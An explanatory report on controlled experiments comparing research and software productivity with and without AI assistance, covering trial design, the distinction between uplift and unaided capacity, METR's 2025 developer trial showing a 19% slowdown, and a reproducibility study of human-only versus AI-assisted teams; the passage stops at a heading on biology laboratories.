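# Controlled experiments on research productivity with and without AI assistance

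## What does an experiment with and without AI measure?

In a controlled experiment on AI assistance, people do comparable pieces of work, some with AI tools allowed and the rest with them forbidden, and researchers compare the results. Such experiments have covered programming, legal work, customer service and biology. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such experiments. They describe a growing reliance on the findings in decisions about deploying and governing AI.

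The experiments also bear on the less familiar problem of withdrawing AI from research. Suppose an organization hands much of its research to AI systems, which write its code, run its analyses and check its results. Later it finds reason to distrust them, perhaps because a model has introduced errors that staff failed to catch. Before withdrawing the systems, managers need to know how long a typical piece of research would take their staff without AI, and how good it would be. The no-AI condition, in which participants may not use generative AI, is the natural source of this information. But experimenters usually lead with the gap between the two conditions, which measures the difference AI makes rather than how well people work without it.

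### Why chance decides who may use AI

Every task has two possible completion times, one with AI and one without. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the effect of AI on the task is the difference between them. Nobody observes both, because a person who has finished a task cannot do it again for the first time. An experimenter can therefore at best estimate the average effect over many tasks.

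Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not usually gives the wrong average effect of AI. For example, the enthusiasts in an office might take 6 hours over a task with AI and 7 without it, while their less practised colleagues take 10 hours unaided. AI accounts for only 1 hour of the 4-hour gap between the groups, and the other 3 would exist without it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks in one group differ systematically from those left out.

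When a coin toss decides who may use AI, enthusiasts and sceptics are split roughly evenly between the two groups. Any remaining difference between the groups is due to chance and tends to shrink as the groups grow. The average time taken by the group without AI can then be used to estimate how long the other group would have taken without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, calls random assignment the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available, though it accepts weaker designs where randomization is impossible.

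Participants are randomly assigned permission to use AI, but those who have permission may choose not to use it. The experiment therefore measures the average effect of access to AI, which can differ from the effect of using it. This is useful to an organization considering whether to withdraw AI tools, because it would be removing access.

Participants randomly assigned to work without AI may still be exposed to it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI in chemistry and biology, lists several ways this can happen: search engines have AI built in, participants consult chatbots after hours, and participants pass on what they have learned. If AI helps, this exposure narrows the gap between the conditions. It distorts an estimate of what people can do alone more directly, because some of the hours counted as unaided were aided. Participants also know which condition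 they are in, and *Principles and Guidelines* warns that those without AI may get discouraged and make less effort, or work unusually hard to prove that they can keep up. Either reaction changes the time measured in the no-AI condition without any change in skill.

### Assigning people, periods or tasks

The simplest design assigns half the participants to work with AI throughout and half to work without it. Someone in the no-AI group can stay there for weeks and get used to working unaided, so this is the closest of the common designs to a lasting withdrawal of AI. But the results are noisy because some people are much faster than others. Suppose average times vary between people with a standard deviation of 4 hours, and one person's times vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 2 hours. With twenty people in two groups of ten, doing one task each, the standard error of the difference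 between the groups is √(2 × (4² + 2²)/10), or 2 hours. If AI saves 2 hours per task, the saving is no larger than the typical error.

People who dislike working without AI may also refuse to join an experiment if its design could keep them from using it for the whole trial. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, considered this design for its studies of software developers and expected it to worsen the selection of participants and detect effects less reliably. When colleagues share their work, experimenters may also have to assign whole teams, which leaves fewer units to compare.

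A within-subject design has the same person work under both conditions, so that differences between people cancel out. If the same twenty people do one task with AI and one without, and AI saves everyone the same amount of time, the standard error falls to √(2 × 2²/20), or about 0.6 hours. Little of the improvement comes from the extra tasks, because giving each person in the separate groups two tasks would still leave a standard error of 1.9 hours. Statisticians call this design a crossover, and *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) gives the removal of differences between people as the main reason it is so common.

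When each participant works both with and without AI, the order matters because people improve with practice. Experiments usually correct for this by having half the participants start with AI and half without it. Suppose that AI saves 2 hours on a 10-hour task and that practice saves 1 hour in the second period. Participants who start with AI take 8 hours and then 9, while those who start without it take 10 and then 7. The differences are 1 hour and 3 hours, which average to the true saving of 2 hours.

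This arithmetic fails if the first period affects the second in only one group. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) defines a carry-over effect as the difference between a person's results in the same period and under the same condition after two histories that differ in one earlier treatment. Suppose that using AI first leaves people out of practice, so their unaided task takes 11 hours instead of 9. Both gaps are now 3 hours, and the experimenter concludes that AI saves 3 hours. Carry-over can also make unaided work faster, if people learn a technique from the AI and keep using it.

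Experimenters who run crossovers often insert a break between treatments so that the effect of the first doesn't carry over into the second. In *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018), the break lasted 30 minutes, and the researchers conceded that the right length is hard to know. Crossovers are most common for treatments whose effect vanishes when they stop, according to *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023), and it is far from clear that the effect of working with AI for months would vanish in this way. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2024) reviewed 67 experiments and found that analysts had modelled carry-over in about 3% of them. An organization planning to withdraw AI would want to know the size of the carry-over, and removal tests try to measure it by giving people AI help and then testing their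 performance without it.

Task-level randomization randomly assigns each task to be done with or without AI. The best-known example is METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. Because the same people work in both conditions, differences between people largely cancel here as well. They also do both kinds of task during the same weeks, so practice affects the two conditions about equally.

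Tasks vary in difficulty, however, and random assignment may put more of the harder ones in one condition. Experimenters can correct for this by collecting a forecast of each task's length before assigning it. They have less control over which tasks participants submit, and a participant can withhold those she would hate to do without AI. Participants also switch between working with and without AI, so they may never go more than a day or two without it. The time they take on tasks without AI is probably closer to what it would be in the first week after losing access than in the sixth month.

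### Uplift and unaided capacity

Uplift is the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. When performance is measured by time, uplift is the hours taken without AI divided by the hours taken with it, so a task that takes 10 hours without AI and 8 with it has an uplift of 1.25. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because it suggests improvement, but the ratio can fall below 1. A task that takes 19% longer with AI has an uplift of about 0.84.

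Unaided capacity is what a person or team can do without AI in absolute terms, such as hours per task or the share of tasks solved. Experimenters cannot determine it from uplift alone. Suppose two teams start at the same point on the 10-hour task from before, and a year later experimenters measure an uplift of 2 in each.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams at the start | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
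| Team A a year later | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Team B a year later | 16 | 8 | 2 |

Team A has better tools and has lost no skill. Team B works no faster with AI than it did a year ago, and its uplift has risen only because its members have become worse at the task on their own. A manager who looked only at Team B's AI-aided work would see 8 hours in both years, and one who looked only at its uplift would see an improvement. The loss of skill shows up in the time the task takes without AI, which is still 10 hours for Team A but has risen to 16 for Team B.

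An uplift of 2 means that either team would fall to half its present pace without AI. It doesn't show how long each task would then take. If the organization can tolerate up to 12 hours per task, only Team A could carry on.

The forum post *Cyborg evals* illustrates the same worry with a software task that took engineers 8 hours in 2024 and takes them 20 now, because they have grown used to AI. The post offers no measurements, so the numbers only illustrate a possibility. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide large shifts in absolute capability. That concern was about reference points that rise as AI spreads into ordinary tools, but a falling one distorts the ratio just as much. Detecting the fall requires comparable tasks at both dates, since harder tasks would also raise the no-AI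 time from 10 hours to 16.

Fallback readiness is an organization's ability to continue its essential research at an acceptable speed and quality after withdrawing its AI systems. It depends on more than unaided capacity. Team A can still do the task in 10 hours without AI, but if it had used AI to take on twice as many projects, it would have to drop half of them or miss its deadlines after the withdrawal.

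### Time, quantity, quality and value

Hours per task, the outcome used so far, is a good measure when the task stays fixed and the finished work is equally good in both conditions, but the quality often differs. Some developers in METR's later trial said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Time saved at first can then be lost later. If an analysis takes 8 hours with AI and 10 without, but one AI-aided analysis in five contains an error that takes 15 hours to trace, the average time with AI is 11 hours. Graders who do not know which condition produced the work can catch some of these flaws. But if the organization withdraws AI because it fears hidden flaws, even careful grading of the AI-aided work is open to doubt, and the no-AI results are more reliable.

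Counting output is easier than judging it, but less informative. AI can produce longer code that does the same job, and developers can split one change into several. In METR's 2025 trial, tasks where AI was allowed yielded 47% more lines of code per forecasted hour of work, but took longer than tasks where it was not. In a note on researchers at the AI company Anthropic, METR (2026) conjectured that AI might speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that has only 5% to 20% of the value of normal code. If people worked twenty times as fast on code with 5% of the value, an hour of that work would be worth as much as an hour of ordinary coding without AI.

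Value is what managers usually care about, and it diverges from speed because people change what they do once some tasks become cheap. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, works through the case of an engineer with an 8-hour day who writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code), at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to express the gain:

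- The old day's work would have taken 8 hours without AI and takes 6 with it, an uplift of 1.33.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI and takes 8 with it, an uplift of 1.5.
- The uplift in value lies in between. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41.

The range widens as the tools improve. If a pull request took 5 hours before AI and takes 1 hour now, the figures become 1.67 for the old work, 3 for the new work and 2.24 for value. METR's ordering assumes that people divide their time to get the most value, and that they know how much AI helps with each task. The ordering can reverse when they misjudge how much it helps.

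Self-reported gains are also larger for speed than for value. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the median gains in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. To illustrate the difference, METR describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but matters little to the project. METR doubts that the true gains are as large as respondents reported.

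The choice of tasks matters just as much when AI is taken away. An engineer who loses AI would go back to her old mix of tasks rather than spend 12 hours reproducing what she did in a day with AI. In METR's first example, she would return to four documents and four pull requests and lose 29% of the value of her work, while the time ratio suggests a loss of a third. In the second, she would lose 55%, while the ratio suggests two-thirds. Both figures assume that she still works as fast without AI as she did before she had it. To check that assumption, an organization would have to time its staff without AI on research that is too important to drop.

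## What did METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers find?

METR's 2025 trial came fairly close to a controlled experiment on research productivity, but it studied software development. Becker and colleagues timed 16 developers on tasks they would have done anyway, in projects they already helped maintain. The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, yet the developers believed AI had made them faster. The trial ran between February and June 2025, so the 19% applies to the AI tools of those months.

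### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 active contributors to large open-source projects, whose code is public and open to outside contributions. Most had more than ten years of experience as software engineers. On average, they had worked on their project for 5 years and made 1,500 changes to its code. The projects were about 10 years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average, and they had strict standards for new contributions.

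Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features. The researchers asked for tasks that would take two hours or less, with larger jobs split into pieces of about that size. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences, because it treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The coin toss ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

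Developers did their tasks in any order they liked and usually recorded their screens. They logged their own working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague reviewed the code. The researchers paid them $150 an hour. They offered no bonus for speed because it might have led developers to cut corners or split tasks into smaller ones. Hourly pay gives people little reason to hurry, while screen recording probably keeps them from getting distracted. The times in both conditions may therefore differ from those in ordinary work.

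On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. The researchers gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and taught them the basics in a half-hour call. Most used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. In about 16% of the analysed screen recordings of these tasks, the developer never prompted a model, though in the great majority of those recordings they did use AI autocomplete.

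The no-AI condition ruled out all generative AI, including chatbots, coding agents, and autocomplete that relies on a language model, such as GitHub Copilot. Developers could still use ordinary autocomplete, which completes names already present in the code, and search engines, some of which have AI built in. The researchers found forbidden AI use in 3 of the 54 no-AI recordings they checked, at least one of them apparently accidental. The no-AI times therefore measure how fast these developers worked without chatbots and coding assistants, though they may have had some AI help through search. Staff would work under similar conditions at an organization that withdrew its own AI systems but still allowed ordinary web search.

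### From a gap of 34% to an estimate of 19%

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Becker and colleagues define the change in completion time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

An S of 0.19 means tasks took 19% longer with AI, and an S of −0.5 would mean they took half as long. Uplift is 1/(1 + S).

The raw averages give S = 0.34, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition. Before anyone knew the assignments, developers forecast how long each task would take without AI. Their forecasts averaged 116 minutes for tasks in the AI condition and 106 minutes for tasks in the no-AI condition. Chance could easily produce this difference, but it makes AI look worse than it was.

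The researchers corrected for it with a log-linear regression, which compares the logarithms of completion times among tasks with similar forecasts:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + ε

Here AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is what the other terms don't explain. Logarithms suit an effect that is proportional to the length of the task. If AI makes tasks a fifth longer, it adds 6 minutes to a half-hour task and 36 minutes to a three-hour one, but it adds the same amount to the logarithm of both. That amount is β, and S equals e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives the 19% increase. Because developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, the assignment could not influence the forecasts, and including them in the regression makes the estimate more precise without biasing it.

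Becker and colleagues attribute the drop from 34% to 19% to the harder tasks in the AI condition, but that may be only part of the reason. The forecasts differ by about 9%, and adjusting for this still leaves AI tasks about 23% longer (1.34 / 1.09 ≈ 1.23). The use of logarithms probably accounts for the rest, because a few very long tasks raise an ordinary average much more than an average of logarithms.

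The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer (an uplift of 0.98 to 0.72), so the data are compatible with a very small slowdown or one twice as large as the estimate. The researchers calculated the effect in four other ways, including the raw ratio, and tasks took longer with AI in all of them. AI tasks took longer at nearly every point in the distribution, from the quickest to the slowest, so a few very slow tasks don't explain all of the difference.

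### What developers expected

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The trial's own estimate was a 19% increase. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' estimate implies 80 minutes with it, and the trial's implies 119.

Outside experts were further off. Becker and colleagues told 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists how the trial worked and which projects took part, and offered them money for predicting the result accurately. The economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time with AI, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

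The evidence that developers overestimated AI is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero at one end, but all of it is far from the 20% reduction in time that developers believed AI had given them. In a post on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) said it had considered leading with the overestimate for this reason and because it expected that finding to apply in more settings. It led with the slowdown because it trusted the measurement and did not want to play down an unwelcome result. The trial was not designed to explain the overestimate, as Nate Rush, one of its authors, told the IBM writer Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* He left the causes to later studies.

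The forecasts also show which part of the comparison the developers got wrong. The actual times in the table are calculated from the overall average of 2 hours per task and the raw gap of 34%.

| Average minutes per task | 110 tasks without AI | 136 tasks with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for working without AI | 106 | 116 |
| Forecast for working with AI | 82 | 87 |
| Actual time | about 101 | about 135 |

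The developers finished tasks without AI about 5 minutes faster than they had forecast, but tasks with AI took them about 48 minutes longer than forecast. They predicted their average speed without AI well but misjudged how AI would change it.

The developers' accurate forecasts of how long work would take without AI are encouraging for an organization that might have to withdraw it, but the evidence is limited. The developers were forecasting short tasks in code they had known for years, and most had spent only tens to hundreds of hours with language models before the trial, so they had plenty of unaided work to judge from. People may also fit their work to the time they have forecast, which would make the forecasts look better than they are.

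Forecasts that are accurate on average can also be far off on single tasks. For tasks without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. The square of the correlation is about 0.35, so the forecasts account for about 35% of the variation in actual times. A manager could use such forecasts to plan a quarter's work, but not to promise a date for a particular fix.

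The correlation was slightly higher for tasks with AI, at 0.64, even though those forecasts were far too low. Underestimating every task by the same proportion does not lower the correlation. Someone who forecasts exactly half the true time for every task has a correlation of 1. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones in both conditions.

### Where the time went

To see how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues had people watch 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of the hours worked, and label each activity to within about 10 seconds. They excluded recordings that showed forbidden AI use, had long corrupted stretches, or differed in length from the logged time by more than 20%. That left 84 hours of recordings from 74 tasks, 44 of which allowed AI.

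With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. Together, these took roughly 15 minutes of a task that lasts 119 minutes with AI. Developers were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time, with nothing happening on the screen.

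These figures make a slowdown plausible but don't prove what caused it. The labellers began with the shorter recordings, so the data may be missing tasks on which a developer lost hours to a failing tool.

The researchers also examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using the recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between subsets of tasks. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten. With only 246 tasks, they could not test so many explanations rigorously, and they describe this part of their work as speculative.

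The AI's unreliability probably contributed to the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions they got in Cursor. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all of it and wrote the solution himself. Accepted code also took time to check and fix. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

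The size of the projects probably made the AI less reliable. One developer said the AI introduced as many errors as it fixed during a large code reorganization, and another watched it edit unrelated parts of a long file.

Much of what maintainers know about a project is also not written down. One participant explained that he and his colleagues knew what data would pass through their code, so they knew to keep a particular line to handle an old, unusual case. The model had no access to this knowledge, and he found it hard to include everything of that kind in his instructions.

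Over-optimism probably also contributed to the slowdown. It helps explain why developers who were free to ignore AI kept using it, since they did not notice that it was slowing them down. In a comment Davison quotes, Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 developers, compared a language model to a "dopamine shortcut button" that might solve the whole problem at once. He wrote that people keep pressing it even if it works only 1% of the time, because pressing it is more enjoyable than the gruelling alternative. He added that social media can easily cause delays as well.

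Anthony's account suggests that some developers gave up speed for more pleasant work. Becker and colleagues considered this possibility but could not determine whether it was true. One developer felt that working with AI took less effort, while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they probably got some benefit from it other than the speedup they had imagined.

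### Familiar tasks

The fifth likely contributor, the developers' familiarity with their projects, matters most for judging what people can do without AI. During the second half of the trial, developers rated their experience with each kind of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert) before the coin toss. AI slowed them more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 than on those they rated lower, and more on tasks they could do from memory than on those for which they needed to look things up.

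Someone who knows a project well can go straight to the faulty line and fix it in 20 minutes. Explaining the problem to a model and checking its answer may take longer. One participant wrote of the specialized code he maintained that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when developers save or share changes. He estimated that the task would have taken him three more hours without AI. His estimate fits the pattern in the ratings, but he was guessing about a condition he did not experience, and the developers' guesses about AI were too generous on average.

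The developers consistently overestimated how much AI would help, but they had some sense of which tasks it suited. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to cut the time by at least a third, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell.

An uplift below 1 may therefore reflect a strong performance without AI as much as a weak tool. Permanently losing access to AI in early 2025 would not have slowed these developers down, at least on the kind of work in the trial. They would probably have lost more time on unfamiliar code. If AI systems have written most of an organization's code, its staff may be familiar with little of it, and the trial did not measure how long people in that position take to work without AI.

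The evidence for the role of familiarity is only moderate. It comes from about half of the tasks and relies on the developers' own ratings. Familiarity was not randomly assigned, so familiar tasks may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Objections to the trial

The sample of 16 developers is small. Becker and colleagues reply that they randomized tasks rather than people, and that 246 tasks are enough to detect an effect of this size among these developers. They also recalculated the confidence interval using methods that account for similarities between tasks done by the same developer. Two of these methods gave much the same interval, and a third, which treats the developers themselves as a random sample, gave a somewhat wider one. The original interval ends only 2 percentage points from zero, so a slightly wider one could include no effect. The researchers also estimate that only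 three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so a different group of 16 might have produced a noticeably different average.

Recht (2025) makes a more fundamental criticism in *Are developers finally out of a job*, arguing that the tasks were not independent because people get tired and learn. One participant discovered through Cursor that his project already contained a useful function for writing tests. If he later used that knowledge on a task without AI, it made AI look worse. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning the assignments. If they did the no-AI tasks first, while fresh, AI would again look worse than it was. The researchers heard no reports of developers doing this, but they didn't follow the developers' whole working day and say they cannot rule it out.

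Recht also objects that the regression assumes the same proportional effect for everyone, and concludes that the design cannot yield a precise figure. This objection casts more doubt on the exact percentage than on the direction of the result. When tasks are assigned at random, the regression still estimates an average effect even if the effect varies between people. But converting that average from logarithms into a percentage change in completion time requires the unexplained variation to be unrelated to AI use, which would not hold if, for example, AI made times more erratic. Recht would have preferred simple averages and the raw data, and METR has since published the full dataset.

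Beginners' mistakes with the tools don't seem to have caused the slowdown, though many readers wondered whether the developers lacked practice. Before the trial, 93% had used language models, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those with and without Cursor experience. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI also made little difference.

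METR's trial included too few experienced Cursor users to show what extensive practice with the tool does. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and his tasks took about 25% less time with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had spent more than 100 hours with Cursor. His tasks took longer with AI, and adding them to the group brought the estimated effect to roughly zero.

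A gain among experienced users would also be hard to interpret. Becker and colleagues point out that it could come from a loss of unaided skill, as in the example of Team B, and the trial was too short to measure such a loss.

The participants knew they were in a study of AI, and some said afterwards that this had led them to use it too much. In a closing survey, the researchers asked them whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. The answers had no clear relation to the slowdown, though the estimated slowdown was somewhat larger for experimenters and heavy users than for normal users. Overuse could therefore explain part of the 19%. The check relies on developers' memories of how they had worked, and each group had only a few developers.

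The developers may also have worked unusually hard on the tasks without AI. The blog Second Thoughts calls this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. It argues that the extra effort should fade as the novelty wears off, and that the trial showed no such fading over an average of about 15 tasks per person. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because developers who kept up the extra effort throughout the trial would show no fading either. If the effect was present, it would matter more for a fallback plan than most of the other objections, because the no-AI times would be better than the developers could sustain in ordinary work.

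The developers logged their own hours, so they could have misremembered them or recorded them differently with and without AI. For tasks with screen recordings, Becker and colleagues compared the logs with the length of the recordings. Tasks were 25% longer with AI according to the recordings and 24% longer according to the logs, so careless logging is unlikely to explain the result. But the recordings also depended on the developers, who started and stopped them and often didn't record small changes after a review. Neither source shows how much time a developer spent thinking about a problem away from the computer.

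Developers didn't finish every task on their lists, which could bias the comparison if they were more likely to abandon hard tasks when they couldn't use AI. Some ran out of time, leaving 7 no-AI tasks and 6 AI tasks undone. Among developers who finished everything, tasks still took 21% longer with AI. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard. They told the researchers that the ban on AI was not the reason, and the researchers reviewed the dropped tasks and agreed. However, the average of 101 minutes covers only completed tasks. An organization that lost its AI systems would also have to deal with tasks its staff could not complete.

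The slower work done with AI showed little sign of being better. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after a review when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also judged code quality to be similar in both conditions. About an eighth of the tasks had no review by the end of the trial, so the researchers had to fill in the missing times. Even when they assumed an extra hour of changes for every unreviewed task done without AI and none for those done with AI, tasks still took 14% longer with AI.

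### The tools of early 2025

Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with or without its extended reasoning mode, on more than half of the AI-allowed tasks in the analysed recordings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about another quarter. Becker and colleagues warned that better models could soon reverse the result in the same setting. In preliminary tests on tasks from several of these projects, agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by themselves, though they usually left out tests or documentation that the projects required.

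By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier. Its follow-up study could not reliably measure how much more, because so many developers were unwilling to work without AI. The 19% slowdown is best read as a finding about a particular group of experts using AI tools that newer ones have since replaced.

A better model could reduce the 135 minutes that tasks took with AI, but not the 101 minutes they took without it.

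## What have trials on other software and research tasks found?

Before METR's 2025 trial, experiments had mostly found that AI made software developers faster or more productive. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked professional programmers to write a simple web server, some of them with the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot. Paradis and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?*, timed Google engineers on one programming task. Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers at three companies and counted the pull requests they completed in their ordinary jobs. All three trials tested older tools than METR's did.

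| Historical trial | Work | Result with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | One set task, a simple web server | 56% shorter | 2.3 |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | One set task at Google | 21% shorter | 1.3 |
| Cui and colleagues, 2024 | Ordinary work at three companies | 26% more pull requests | 1.3 |

Other early studies also found gains. In their review, Becker and colleagues report increases of 14% to 51% in studies that counted developers' output. They also cite a trial by Weber and colleagues in which programmers with AI met the requirements of artificial tasks at a 65% higher rate.

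These studies found gains and METR found a loss, even though METR's developers had the newer models. The difference must therefore come from the tasks, the people, the outcomes measured or chance.

### Set tasks, unfamiliar code and counts of output

Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a very basic HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, and the programmers could see the automatic tests it had to pass. Becker and colleagues object that most software work is very different, and that the model had probably seen many similar programs during training. The task also needed little background knowledge, whereas METR's developers knew a great deal about their projects that the model did not.

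Whether AI saves time can depend on how well someone knows the code. Suppose a fix takes 20 minutes once someone understands the code. A maintainer already does, but a newcomer has to spend an hour reading it first. If AI halves the reading time but adds 10 minutes of prompting and checking, the maintainer's time rises from 20 minutes to 30, and the newcomer's falls from 80 to 60. The uplift is 0.67 for the maintainer and 1.33 for the newcomer.

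Most earlier studies found larger gains among less experienced workers, which is partly why Becker and colleagues chose to study experts. In the example, the newcomer gains more from AI but still takes four times as long as the maintainer without it. An organization with many such newcomers would see a large uplift from AI, and withdrawing it would cause a serious problem.

Automatic tests can also make AI look better than a human reviewer would. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR examined fixes that AI agents had written for a benchmark of real software problems. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Those agents worked alone, so the proportion may be quite different for code that a person writes with an assistant. But a trial that measures time only until the tests pass will leave out any time spent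 on repairs afterwards.

Pull-request counts can rise without any extra work if developers split up their changes. But they can also include useful work that fixed tasks leave out. If AI makes a small repair easy enough to be worth doing, the repair adds to the count, but it would not have been on a list of tasks developers already planned to do. Some of the gain that Cui and colleagues found could come from work of this kind.

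Chance may also account for part of the disagreement. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. If so, 95% of repeated trials would find task completion times between 55% shorter and 193% longer with AI. The estimated probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. The range of completion times is wide largely because of the assumption, which nobody can check without repeating the trial several times. Still, METR's confidence interval covers only one group of developers, and results for other groups could differ by much more than that interval suggests.

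These trials tell a research organization little about how much people can do without AI. Peng and colleagues' programmers took about 161 minutes without Copilot and 71 with it. The 161 minutes does measure unaided work, but only on a beginner's exercise. Cui and colleagues measured their comparison group's output in weekly pull requests, and that number depends on how each company divides up its work.

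### Checking published research

Much of research is checking whether results are right, and measures of coding speed capture little of that. One way to check a published result is a computational reproduction, which means running the original code on the original data and comparing the output with the published figures. The checker may also look for mistakes in the analysis and run robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds. An organization that had stopped trusting its AI systems would need much the same skills to review the work those systems had done.

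In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which checked the reproducibility of published papers in quantitative social science. Human-only teams worked without AI, AI-assisted teams could use tools such as ChatGPT, and AI-led teams gave an AI minimal guidance and left the checking to it.

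Brodeur and colleagues found that human-only teams reproduced results about as often as AI-assisted teams, and both did far better than AI-led teams. Human-only teams also found significantly more major errors than the other two groups, and AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams. Human-only and AI-assisted teams also outperformed AI-led teams at proposing robustness checks and carrying them out.

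Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) conclude in the journal version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, that AI assistance had no measurable advantage and that teams using it detected fewer major errors. The lower detection rate is worrying because a manager could easily miss it. Two teams that both reproduce the published numbers look equally competent, even if one has overlooked a mistake that invalidates the paper.

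It is less clear why AI-assisted teams found fewer errors. They may have spent time writing prompts while the human-only teams read code, or they may have trusted the AI's assurance that the code was fine. If the AI were taken away, teams would regain the lost time immediately, but people used to trusting its assurances might take longer to become careful readers again.

The study is especially useful to an organization considering withdrawing AI because it has a no-AI group doing real research work. Its results suggest that removing AI would not have made the assisted teams noticeably worse at reproducing results, and might have made them better at finding errors. However, the researchers assigned whole teams, so the effective sample size is 103 rather than 288. If each group had about 34 teams and 80% of them succeeded, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about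 10 percentage points, so a modest benefit from AI could have gone undetected.

The number of errors found per team is also an incomplete measure of unaided capacity. Human-only teams found more errors than the others, but a manager would also want to know what share of a paper's errors they found. A team that finds two major errors may have found all of them, or only a third if the paper contains six. To measure the share, an experimenter needs papers whose errors are already known, for instance because someone planted them.

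The comparison with AI-led teams is becoming outdated faster than the rest of the study. Brodeur and colleagues report a 37% rate of autonomous reproduction and suggest that AI could be useful where human review would be too expensive or too slow. Newer agents may well do better, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) argues this in its title. Better agents could also make AI-assisted teams more effective, but the human-only results would still apply, at least to researchers who had not come to rely on AI for such checks.

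In a widely cited 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after getting an AI tool. He wrote that the company introduced the tool to its scientists in random order, which would have removed selection effects and made the finding look unusually strong. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, so the 44% figure should not be used in any estimate of what AI does for researchers or what they would lose without it.

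### Novices in a biology laboratory

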